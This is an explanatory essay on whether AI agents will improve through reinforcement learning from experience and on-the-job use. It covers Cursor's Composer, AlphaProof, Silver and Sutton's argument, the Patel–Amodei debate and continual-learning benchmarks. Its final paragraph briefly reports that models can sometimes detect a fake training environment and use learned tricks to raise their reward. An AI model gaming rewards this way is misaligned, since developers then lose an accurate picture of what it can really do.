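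However, Cursor describes doing the model's RL on difficult problems in environments that large groups of AI agents built and tested to engineers' specifications, not on live use. It does not say whether the logs also supplied rewards, for instance by marking which edits users had kept, nor does it measure how much the logs improved the model.

The announcement also discloses that an old copy of Cursor's own code had accidentally entered the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the benchmark out of its published comparison and removed the code from the training data for future models. Composer's checkpoints also had to pass CursorBench, among other tests, before release. If training data from a company's daily work overlap with its tests, the tests may no longer detect when an update has made the model worse.

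The companies that collect the data and those that train the models are also moving closer together. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. According to Cursor (2026), the deal gives Cursor access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor had been renamed Grok Build by the end of November.

### Where the method has worked

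Tab, Composer and AdLlama share conditions that many other tasks lack. Each has a narrow objective that its developer can measure from ordinary behaviour, such as a key press or a click. Each also draws on the reactions of very many people, so noise in individual responses matters less. Tab's users react within seconds and Composer's within an hour, so Cursor can collect new data before the model has changed much.

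The robots had no such crowd, but hundreds of attempts were enough because the company paid people to judge and correct them, and each attempt at folding a shirt or making coffee took only minutes. An agent that manages a company's accounts for a year would have neither advantage. Its mistakes might not be found until the annual audit, and few other agents would be doing quite the same job.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell the products being measured. Meta and Physical Intelligence published enough detail for readers to judge how uncertain their results are, while Cursor reported only percentages. Outside researchers could not easily check any of these results without access to the same users or robots.

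## The argument that human data sets a ceiling

Tab, AdLlama and the laundry robots each got better at one narrow job. The prediction that AI in general will improve this way rests on a broader argument, which Silver and Sutton set out in their 2025 essay. In their view, human-written data can take an AI system roughly as far as people have already got, and anything beyond that has to come from the system's own experience. The argument has six steps:

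1. Useful human data is running out. Developers have already used most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. Imitation cannot exceed what people know. No existing text contains a theorem or a technology that nobody has discovered yet.
3. New data must therefore come from a source that improves as the agent improves. A fixed procedure for generating data would soon have nothing left to teach.
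4. Experience is such a source, because a stronger agent can attempt harder things and learn from the results.
5. The world supplies the rewards that this kind of learning needs, in quantities such as costs, exam results and heart rates.
6. Experience will therefore become the main source of improvement, on a scale that dwarfs today's human data.

In the second step, Silver and Sutton claim that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. They do not propose to stop using human data.

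### Three eras and four features

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three eras, according to how much of the field's effort and computing went into RL. In the era of simulation, agents learned by trial and error, mostly in games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and found strategies that changed how people play. But these agents needed a simulator and a precisely defined reward, and their success never extended to open-ended problems.

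In the era of human data, language models learned from text and gained a breadth that no game-playing agent had. Silver and Sutton think the field gave up agents that discover things for themselves in exchange for this breadth. They expect the era of experience to bring back discovery and keep the breadth. If RL's share of computing is the measure, the SemiAnalysis estimate suggests that the era of experience is already under way at Anthropic and OpenAI, though almost entirely in training before release.

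Unlike today's assistants, agents in the new era would work in long streams of experience. A language tutor, for example, would follow one student for years and could choose a lesson that helps only months later. The agents' actions and observations would also be grounded in an environment, so besides exchanging text with a user, they would operate computers, read sensors or steer a telescope.

The agents' rewards would also be grounded, meaning they would come from what actually happened, such as a student's exam result. In RLHF, by contrast, a rater judges the lesson without seeing what the student learns from it. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits performance, because an agent cannot discover a method that its raters underestimate. People can still supply grounded rewards, for instance by baking a cake from the agent's recipe and reporting how it tasted.

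Finally, agents would plan with a world model, which learns to predict the results of their actions. Before recommending a gym, a health assistant could predict how the user's heart rate and sleep would change, then correct the model if the prediction was wrong. Silver and Sutton also expect agents to find more efficient ways of reasoning than human language.

### What AlphaProof learned from

The essay's main evidence is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced after that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), including Silver, explain how AlphaProof works in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

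AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At each step, the agent reads what it still has to prove and writes a tactic, a short command that might introduce a new quantity or split a goal into two. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it. The agent loses one point per tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. A network with three billion weights generates possible tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search program uses both to choose which lines of argument to explore.

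DeepMind first trained this network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 individual steps from human-written Lean proofs. In the RL that followed, the agent tried to prove or disprove problems from a collection of about 80 million, and DeepMind trained it on the attempts that Lean accepted. A scheduling program favoured problems that the agent solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the practice got harder as the agent improved. The third and fourth steps describe this kind of data source.

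Hubert and colleagues tested the network throughout the RL phase. Its success rate on competition problems it had not trained on rose well above that of the network that had only imitated human proofs. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with very little search, and earlier versions could not match that even with vastly more search.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and their combined score matched a silver medallist's, a first for AI. The result did not yet go beyond human knowledge, because the people who set the problems already knew the answers.

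AlphaProof is weaker evidence that experience far exceeds human data. Silver and Sutton compare the hundred million proofs it generated with the hundred thousand human proofs it started from, but leave out its pretraining on 300 billion tokens. To match that amount, the generated proofs would have to average 3,000 tokens each, or about 180 steps of the length humans write. Human proofs also made up 10% of every training batch throughout the RL phase.

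People also supplied the questions. DeepMind made the 80 million problems by having a language model translate about a million existing ones into Lean, often in several versions. Translating them took about 100,000 chip-days of computing, more than the 80,000 used for RL. By the end of training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the collection and had little left to learn from it.

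DeepMind therefore needed new training problems for the Olympiad. A language model wrote many variants of each Olympiad problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on them for two to three days before it found a proof. An agent's experience keeps improving only if it keeps receiving harder tasks. Live use has an advantage here because users bring new problems every day.

A fixed procedure for generating data can also go further than the third step suggests. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a geometry prover trained on millions of synthetic examples. Plane geometry suits this approach because, unlike most subjects, it has a few rules that a program can apply repeatedly with valid results every time.

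### The theorems of 2026

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from supervised learning on human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". They cited no measurement, but others shared this view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that would give way to a new age of research.

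AI as a whole did not slow down over the next year and a half. This does not refute the claim, because the leading laboratories were also using more RL, which could have sustained progress even if training on more human text brought little further improvement. A direct test would have required a laboratory to keep scaling imitation alone and publish the results.

Mathematics offers a better test of the second step, that imitation cannot exceed what people know. In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed specifies where the zeros of a certain function lie. Claude did not prove the hypothesis (Howlett, 2026, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*), but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey it, according to *Learning more about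 Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026). The previous best figure was 41.6%.

Three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had worked out a proof of the whole hypothesis with Claude. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In September, OpenAI had announced that one of its models helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how fluids flow.

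In December, an internal Claude model constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that three separate proof checkers accept the counterexample.

No human text contained these results, so models that start from human data can clearly go beyond it. Silver and Sutton would agree, provided that the models also learned from experience. To judge whether imitation alone could have been enough, we would need to know how the laboratories trained the models, but the announcements are about the mathematics. Anthropic describes the August model as a research version of Claude and credits the December result to an internal research model. We can't tell from these descriptions how much of the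 models' ability came from text and how much from RL.

The results fit what one would expect from RL with automatic checks. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code to verify the Riemann proof. Lean also checked AlphaProof's attempts during training, and a developer can run such checks at any time without involving a customer.

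Alpöge's months of work with Claude were live use, but neither Harrison Dupré nor ABC News mentions any change to Claude's weights during that time. The theorems therefore give some support to learning from experience where software can check the answer. They don't support the claim that agents must learn from deployment, and in mathematics they count somewhat against it, since the models went beyond what humans knew without any reported help from deployment learning.

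They also expose a weakness in the second step. A library can contain everything needed to prove a theorem that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's August result drew on decades of work by mathematicians. A model that has read more of this work than any one person could may find combinations that everyone missed, using reasoning and computing rather than new observations. The ceiling is much firmer for questions that reasoning alone cannot settle, such as whether a new drug damages the liver.

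### The head start from human text

Most successes of RL outside games began with human data. AlphaProof, Composer and MAI-Thinking-1 all started with pretraining on text, and the laundry robots started with human demonstrations. Some researchers conclude that agents will continue to start from human data and then build on it with experience.

AlphaProof's training shows why the head start matters. DeepMind discarded failed attempts, so the network could learn only from problems it solved. A network that wrote random tactics would almost never complete a proof, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. In Go, by contrast, one side wins even when both play at random, so AlphaZero could learn from its first game without any human examples.

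Patel raised the objection with Sutton in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. He suggested that pretraining gives a model reasonable first guesses, which let it succeed some of the time, and that experience can then improve them. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a guess has to be about something, and that a model that has learned to predict what people would say has no goal and therefore no standard for whether its answer was right.

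Sutton also appealed to history. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* had argued that methods built on human knowledge keep losing to general methods that improve with more computing. In the interview, he granted that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge and then switch to a more scalable method, but he said that in practice they become attached to the human knowledge and others overtake them. When Patel later mentioned that AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor AlphaGo, Sutton replied that it did so by learning from experience without human knowledge.

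His point about goals is a fair criticism of pretraining alone. But once RL begins, a proof checker or a set of tests defines what counts as right, and AlphaProof's first guesses were good enough by that standard for learning to start. The historical argument is a warning about how researchers behave, and it does not show that a model that starts from human text must stop improving sooner than one that doesn't.

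Sutton has since put more weight on what happens after pretraining. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student, accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the model continues to learn afterwards. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. They still want to train a new model from scratch, because in their method the network learns how fast each weight should change while it acquires its knowledge. Javed does not think developers could simply apply this method to an existing model.

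The objection is therefore a problem for Sutton's view that language models are the wrong place to start, but much less of a problem for the essay he wrote with Silver, because that essay's best example began with human mathematics.

### From experience to real-world experience

For most of the essay, "experience" means data from an agent's interaction with any environment, including a proof checker. Silver and Sutton use the word more narrowly when they explain why the change is coming now. They write that the new era will become possible when agents can act and observe in "streams of real-world experience".

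They think this will happen soon because some agents can already operate a computer the way a person does, and RL can solve open-ended reasoning problems. But an agent may use a real computer without learning from the consequences, and AlphaProof learned from consequences only inside Lean. The essay's examples of agents that act in the real world and learn from the results, such as the health assistant and a scientific agent that runs its own experiments, are hypothetical.

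Silver and Sutton recognise that this combination is hard. They say that simulation-era agents never crossed the gap between closed problems with precise rewards and open-ended reality. AlphaProof, however, is largely on the simulation side of that gap. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game "in a perfectly simulated environment", where the agent can return to any earlier position. AlphaProof has a grounded reward and a way to plan, but it can act only by writing tactics. It also has no continuing stream of experience, because each problem starts afresh.

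Sutton makes a similar distinction. When Patel pointed out that AI had won gold at the Olympiad, Sutton answered that "the math problems are different", because an agent can work out the consequences of its actions in mathematics but has to learn them in the physical world. He told Sequoia Capital that Lean resembles Go, because in both the rules determine in advance how each move changes the position. If he is right, success in mathematics is poor evidence about how well agents will learn from the real world, and it cannot show that they don't need to.

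The best argument for real-world experience comes from the history of science. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained to reason from the human thought of its time. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. On this argument, an agent that never tests its beliefs against the world would repeat the mistakes in its training data. This is convincing for empirical questions, since neither a chemist nor a model can learn how strong a new alloy is by rereading old papers.

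Real-world experience does not have to come from deployment, however. A materials laboratory could have an agent run experiments with a robotic arm, train it on the results, and release it only afterwards. Physical Intelligence did much the same when its robots practised folding laundry under supervision.

Learning this way is slow, both in a laboratory and after release. Silver and Sutton note that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, whereas 4,000 of Google's chips could have finished AlphaProof's main RL phase in 20 days. So developers have a strong reason to use checkable or simulated tasks where they can.

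The essay's example of personal assistants is a stronger argument for deployment itself. A health assistant could learn from a trial with volunteers which sleep advice helps most people, but it can learn whether that advice helps a particular user only from that user's sleep after they start following it.

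## The argument that some knowledge appears only on the job

Patel applies the reasoning behind the health assistant to almost all office work. He argues that employees become useful by learning how their particular workplace operates and by correcting their own mistakes. Developers can't collect this information before release, because it doesn't exist until someone is doing the job. A model that loses this information at the end of every session may complete many tasks, but it can't take over the whole job.

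This argument holds even if human data does not limit how capable a model can become. A model that had learned everything ever published would still lack details such as which of a company's clients insists on paper invoices.

### From podcast clips to macrophages

Patel first made the argument from his own work in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours on tools that used language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips. He rated the results five out of ten and complained mainly that they never improved. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them. Its later suggestions were good, but the model did not retain what it had learned about his style after the session ended. His human editors remembered his style and kept noticing small things about what his audience liked.

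Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives a later example, from a biologist he met at a dinner. Her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply overlooks why human workers are valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the biologist's next small task will be different. A separate training pipeline for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can learn the task from a colleague's comments.

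The example shows how much local knowledge a job can involve, but not that this knowledge has to go into a model's weights. The biologist could show a model thirty labelled images from her own slides at the start of each session. Patel also needs the premise that a whole job involves too much of this knowledge to fit in a context window, or too much that nobody can write down.

He also cites as evidence the laboratories' spending on RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most jobs is not close. He accepts that it makes sense to teach a model to use a browser once, for all its copies, but thinks people underestimate how many skills are specific to one company.

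By June 2026, Patel had added an argument about waste. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimates, without giving a source, that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and he argues that this computing does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

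A developer normally has to pay for a model's attempts before it can train on them. In deployment, users have already paid for a huge number of attempts at real work. The computing is not wasted in the ordinary sense, since those users get answers, but most of what a model could learn from the attempts is lost. Cursor's training of Composer is an exception.

### The case for learning within the session

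Patel describes the opposing view as the main research bet of the leading labs. Its most prominent defender is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who explained it to Patel in the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Amodei answers Patel's point about the laboratories' spending by comparing RL with the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it generalized poorly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and could do things that nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression. Amodei expects RL to generalize similarly as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. An environment built around Excel would then be one of many varied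 examples from which a model learns to handle unfamiliar work.

On this view, it hardly matters that models need far more training examples than a person does, because the developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn quickly from its context. Amodei points out that a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens. A new programmer may need six months to understand a codebase, whereas a model reads it and starts work.

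Patel asked about a video editor who has spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei replied that a model could look at all of Patel's previous interviews, the history of his edits and the public's reactions, and ask him and his staff questions. If that is enough, the model could learn by reading what the editor learned in six months on the job, without any update to its weights.

Amodei is not certain of this. He says that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for AI that could match a country of geniuses. He also says that Anthropic is working on continual learning.

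Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar case from the user's side in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argues that if a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them and put them in the context every time. Mowshowitz also reprints a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who agrees that learning on the job is very useful but thought in 2025 that other weaknesses limited AI more on most tasks. Greenblatt doubts that RL is a different kind of process from human learning. He thinks people also notice when something went well and adjust, but judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each case.

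Patel replied to Amodei that programming is unusual because a codebase records most of what a programmer needs to know, and few other jobs leave such a record. This is probably the most important point of disagreement. For example, a negotiator's sense of when a client is bluffing may not appear in any document. But a model that had followed every meeting would have much the same evidence as the negotiator, if all the meetings could fit in its context.

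Patel also doubts that broad training will generalise as far as Amodei hopes. Amodei told him that models may do worse on long contexts because developers trained them on shorter ones. Patel infers that skills learned on short tasks may not transfer well to long ones. He asks why practice at office tasks should then prepare a model to build a company, which developers cannot replay in a simulator. He admits he may be reading too much into Amodei's remark.

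### How much memory a context needs

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. The software stores both in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. The cache lets a model use a fact that has appeared only once, but it grows with every token.

Patel compares the size of this cache with that of the weights, using Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Each of its 80 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes each:

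80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB per token

The model's weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens:

(70 billion × 16 bits) ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, the ratio between the two is

2.6 million ÷ 0.075 ≈ 35 million

In his interview with Amodei, Patel suggested that six months of experience might take 10 to 100 million tokens. At 320 KB per token, the cache for a single user would fill 3.3 to 33 terabytes, while the weights that serve all users take up 0.14 terabytes. Patel concludes that a model cannot learn a job by letting its cache keep growing. He adds that people learn by compressing what they observe, which helps them generalise.

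However, the 35-million-fold ratio compares storage, not knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to record each token. The model computes its cache from those tokens and its weights, so the cache cannot contain more information about the session than the text does. Measured this way, a context holds at most about 230 times as much information per token as the weights (17 ÷ 0.075). The rest of the ratio comes from keeping the text in a form that the model can use immediately. A developer can store the text cheaply on a disk and rebuild the cache when a user returns, although rebuilding a very long cache takes time and computing.

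Engineers have several ways to reduce the computing or memory a session uses. With sparse attention, the model reads only part of the cache for each new token, which saves computing but not always memory. Cache compression stores fewer or smaller lists of numbers. An agent can also search notes on a disk (retrieval) or replace old text with a summary.

Amodei calls long context an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Patel partly agrees. He cites sparse attention and cache compression as working ideas and doubts that network design is the main bottleneck. His arithmetic is therefore a good argument against keeping a full cache of everything an agent has read, but a weak one against learning in context generally.

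Patel's objection to summaries is more practical. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses long sessions into summaries. Patel found that it would then often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz has had the same problem, and suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as programmers do. This should help with code if someone knows at the time which reasons will matter later.

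### Do agents get better with experience?

Tests published in 2026 support Patel's view that today's agents learn poorly on the job. Even *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which argues that agents should learn through memory while the model stays the same, accepts that current agents do not reliably improve over long deployments. The tests give less support to Patel's remedy, because most of them covered only agents with fixed weights.

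Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related problems in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Each agent did every series both with its history and starting afresh on each problem, which gives a measure of learning:

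gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best result was a 25.4% gain, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the same method, 20.2% with the best dedicated memory system, and only 8.6% with a playbook that the system revised after every problem, which cost more than three times as much. The simplest form of in-context learning thus worked as well as the more elaborate methods, which is consistent with Amodei's view, but even the best result was only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback.

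The top system clearly improved at forecasting sales but barely improved at poker or work on a codebase. The codebase result is ambiguous because the agent may have failed to use its history, or it may have learned so much by rereading the code each time that its history added little, as Amodei would expect.

These series were only tens of problems long. Over a longer period, an agent has to condense its experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this often goes wrong. They let a coding agent manage its own memory while it worked through puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The table gives the agent's accuracy with four models.

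| Model | Without memory | Best with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its starting point. Bad experience does not explain the decline, because GPT-5.4 also got worse in another test where Zhang and colleagues gave it correct solutions at every update. Its average accuracy on 33 puzzles fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. On a smaller set of puzzles, its accuracy stayed at 100% when it condensed all the solutions in one pass, but fell to about 50% when it updated its memory after each puzzle. Every rewrite lost details or applied a rule too broadly, and the next rewrite built on the result. Agents that kept raw records of past attempts did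 better, but those records grow without limit, which brings back the memory problem.

Retrieval also has faults. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found retrieval strong on tasks that depend on knowledge, but no method worked well in every setting. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), some methods scored lower than an agent with no memory, perhaps because a memory can resemble the current task without being useful for it. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by storing lessons about code repair separately for each type of task, which raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816.

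Finding the right fact may not be enough either. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that had the correct fact in their context failed to act on it 45 to 53% of the time, a problem that longer contexts alone would not fix.

Experience seems to help more with speed than with the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five leading agents short series of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their files and session history led those that started afresh by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead was only 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved its final results, by 7.6 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which did best without experience, did slightly worse with it.

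This supports Amodei in one respect, since a capable model can often work out in half an hour what an experienced one remembers. But someone would have to show it how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a real job. Professionals wrote 120 series of five connected assignments. In one series, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes that affect an older processor, tests and adapts them, and then writes a notice for customers. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second attempt at each assignment. These low scores do not by themselves show poor learning, because the grading was strict, a failure ended the series, and no agent repeated the exam with its memory erased for comparison.

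Training before release might still make models better at learning on the job. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) used RL to teach a small model to watch another model's attempts and write better instructions for it. They then tested the writer on a type of simulated household task that it had not trained on. The other model succeeded 27.7% of the time with its original instructions, 34.6% with instructions from an untrained writer, and 42.5% with instructions from the trained one. The two higher figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of ten sets of instructions using the same tasks they report results on. But this selection gave the trained writer no advantage, so its lead suggests that a model can learn in advance how to draw lessons from a type of task it has not trained on.

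## Simulated environments and live use as sources of experience

The household tasks in that last experiment were simulated, like most tasks that developers train agents on. Agents can gain experience from both simulated environments and live use, but how much they learn from a single attempt can differ greatly between the two.

| Property | Simulated environment | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | Every attempt can start from the same point | None |
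| Parallel attempts at one task | Hundreds or thousands | Usually one |
| Speed | Depends mostly on computing | Depends on people, deliveries and deadlines |
| Cost per attempt | Computing, plus a share of the building cost | Little extra for the developer if a user has already paid for the work |
| Harm from a failed attempt | Wasted computing | Lost money, time or trust |
| Fidelity | Only what the builders copied | Complete |
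| The user | Absent, or played by another model | Present, and affected by the result |

### A thousand attempts at a bug, one attempt at a purchase

Suppose a developer runs a thousand attempts at the calendar bug in identical containers. In 300 of them, the agent starts by writing a small test that reproduces the crash, and 210 (70%) succeed. In the other 700, it starts by editing the code, and 140 (20%) succeed. Chance would rarely shift this 50-point difference by more than about six points, so starting with a test helps.

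This comparison is as good as a controlled experiment. Every attempt starts from the same text and files, and the policy draws its first action at random according to its probabilities. Only chance separates the 300 attempts from the 700 at that point, so the first action must have caused the difference in results. Later steps are harder to judge because the attempts have diverged by then, but the developer can save a container halfway through an attempt and run more attempts from there.

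Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for a winter coat that costs under $150 and will arrive by Friday. The agent compares three shops and orders a coat, and the customer returns it two weeks later. The agent may have misread the size chart, the coat may have arrived on Saturday, or the customer may have seen a nicer one elsewhere. Nobody can rerun the order with a different coat to see whether the customer would have kept it.

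The method from the calendar example can't learn anything from this purchase. With only one attempt, the reward always equals the group average. The developer has to compare the reward with something else, such as a prediction of how often customers keep what the agent buys. If the prediction is 60%, a returned coat scores 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. That penalty applies equally to misreading the size chart and to sensibly comparing three shops. In the container, the other 999 attempts would help tell the good step from the bad one.

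Cursor Tab shows that a model can still learn from single attempts, because such errors average out over millions of requests. They do so more slowly when the tasks differ. Suppose half of all purchases are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. The variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p). Among repeated attempts at one purchase of either kind, it is

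0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Across a mixture of single attempts, the overall success rate is 50%, so the variance is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The extra 0.16 comes from differences between the purchases and contains no information about the agent's choices. The developer would need about 2.8 times as many attempts (0.25 ÷ 0.09) to measure the effect of a choice equally well, or fewer if they could accurately predict which purchases are hard.

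A company with millions of users could easily manage that. A bigger loss is that averages mostly reveal what helps across many purchases, such as checking the size chart, and reveal little about what this customer likes in a coat. The result also came two weeks late, and a model that changes every few hours would have gone through dozens of versions by then.

The risk of failure also limits what a live agent can try. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that putting an attempt in front of a real user is effectively an A/B test, so the model must meet a much higher minimum standard. Agents often discover new methods by trying strange ideas, as AlphaZero did in Go. In a simulation, a failed idea wastes some computing, but a shop would not want its agent to try strange ideas with customers' money.

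### Checkable but not replayable

RLVR requires a task with a result that software can check. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that the task must also be replayable (Patel's word is "grindable"). This means a developer must be able to run many parallel attempts in a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way.

Patel's evidence is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and programs by clicking and typing. Software can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item on Etsy or submitted a tax return. Yet Patel judged in June 2026 that agents were improving at such work much more slowly than at programming or mathematics. He thinks one underrated reason is that these tasks are hard to replay. A thousand agents can each add the same missing feature to their own copy of a program, but if a developer sent a thousand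 agents through one checkout on Amazon, Amazon would detect and block them.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Patel cites no benchmark for the slow progress, and he mentions two other likely causes, which are that models see much less good visual data than text during pretraining and that an hour of video fills about a million tokens of context. He also expects computer use to improve a great deal once AI can build accurate copies of common websites and applications. If that happens, it will support his view that replay matters but also show that agents could learn to use computers without live training.

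Developers were already buying such copies when he wrote. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the SemiAnalysis analysts Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) estimated in January that a copy of one website often cost about $20,000, and that OpenAI had bought hundreds to develop its ChatGPT Agent. A laboratory pays once and reuses the copy for later models. If agents made a million attempts on one site, the copy would cost two cents per attempt.

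The owners of the original sites can make both kinds of training harder. Kourabi and his co-author write that Amazon blocked ChatGPT Agent from its shop, and that Google made products such as Gmail harder to copy by limiting automated access to them. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them.

Dwarkesh Patel's argument is stronger for tasks that nobody can copy. An agent cannot argue the same case a thousand times before the same jury, or run the same election campaign with one speech changed. The result may take months or years, and the world will have changed by the next attempt. He concludes that agents must learn such skills from small amounts of real interaction.

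But this is also a problem for deployment learning as it works today. If current models need replay because they learn so little from each attempt, they will learn worst from live use, where replay is impossible. Patel accepts this and says models will need to learn much more from each example.

Laboratory science falls in between, because a chemist can repeat an experiment under nearly the same conditions, but each repetition uses up materials and time. Kourabi and his co-author estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for a trivial sum. Periodic Labs, a company that wants to train an AI scientist, plans to test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators before it tries the best ones in a physical laboratory. The physical results would supply the reward, with no customers involved.

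### What simulations leave out

A simulation that is cheap to run and easy to replay may still teach behavior that fails in the real world. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, calls this problem the "sim-to-real gap," a term from robotics. The company Figure trained a virtual robot to walk, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, explains that walking is easier to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything." Simulation works less well for hammering a nail, because the builder has to model all the forces between the hand and the hammer, and a small error can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails with a real hammer.

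Lee thinks most office work is more like hammering than walking because it involves other people. He argues that this is why AI has changed programming and mathematics so much more than law or sales. His distinction fits the training methods that have worked so far, since coding agents learned in containers while the laundry robots had to practise with real cloth. However, many office jobs include tasks with precise rules, such as reconciling two sets of accounts in a spreadsheet, and a developer can simulate those as easily as code. The slow change in other professions may also have causes unrelated to training, such as regulation or habit.

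The user is the hardest part to simulate. A developer can copy the coat shop's website page by page and have another language model play the customer, with written instructions to ask for a coat under $150 by Friday. These instructions set what the simulated customer wants from the beginning, whereas a real customer may not realise they hate hoods until they see the photographs, or may lose patience and phone the shop. The simulated customer will do these things only if its builders thought of them or the model playing it happens to produce them.

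Meta's reward model for AdLlama was in effect a very narrow simulation of Facebook users, and training against it led to more clicks from real users. Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds" is therefore too strong if it means that no useful part of people's behaviour can be simulated. But Meta needed records of real people's clicks to build the model, which predicted only one simple reaction.

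Agents may also behave differently in simulation. Cursor's Cassano says that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake, and then use tricks they have learned for getting a higher reward there. He does not say how often this happens.

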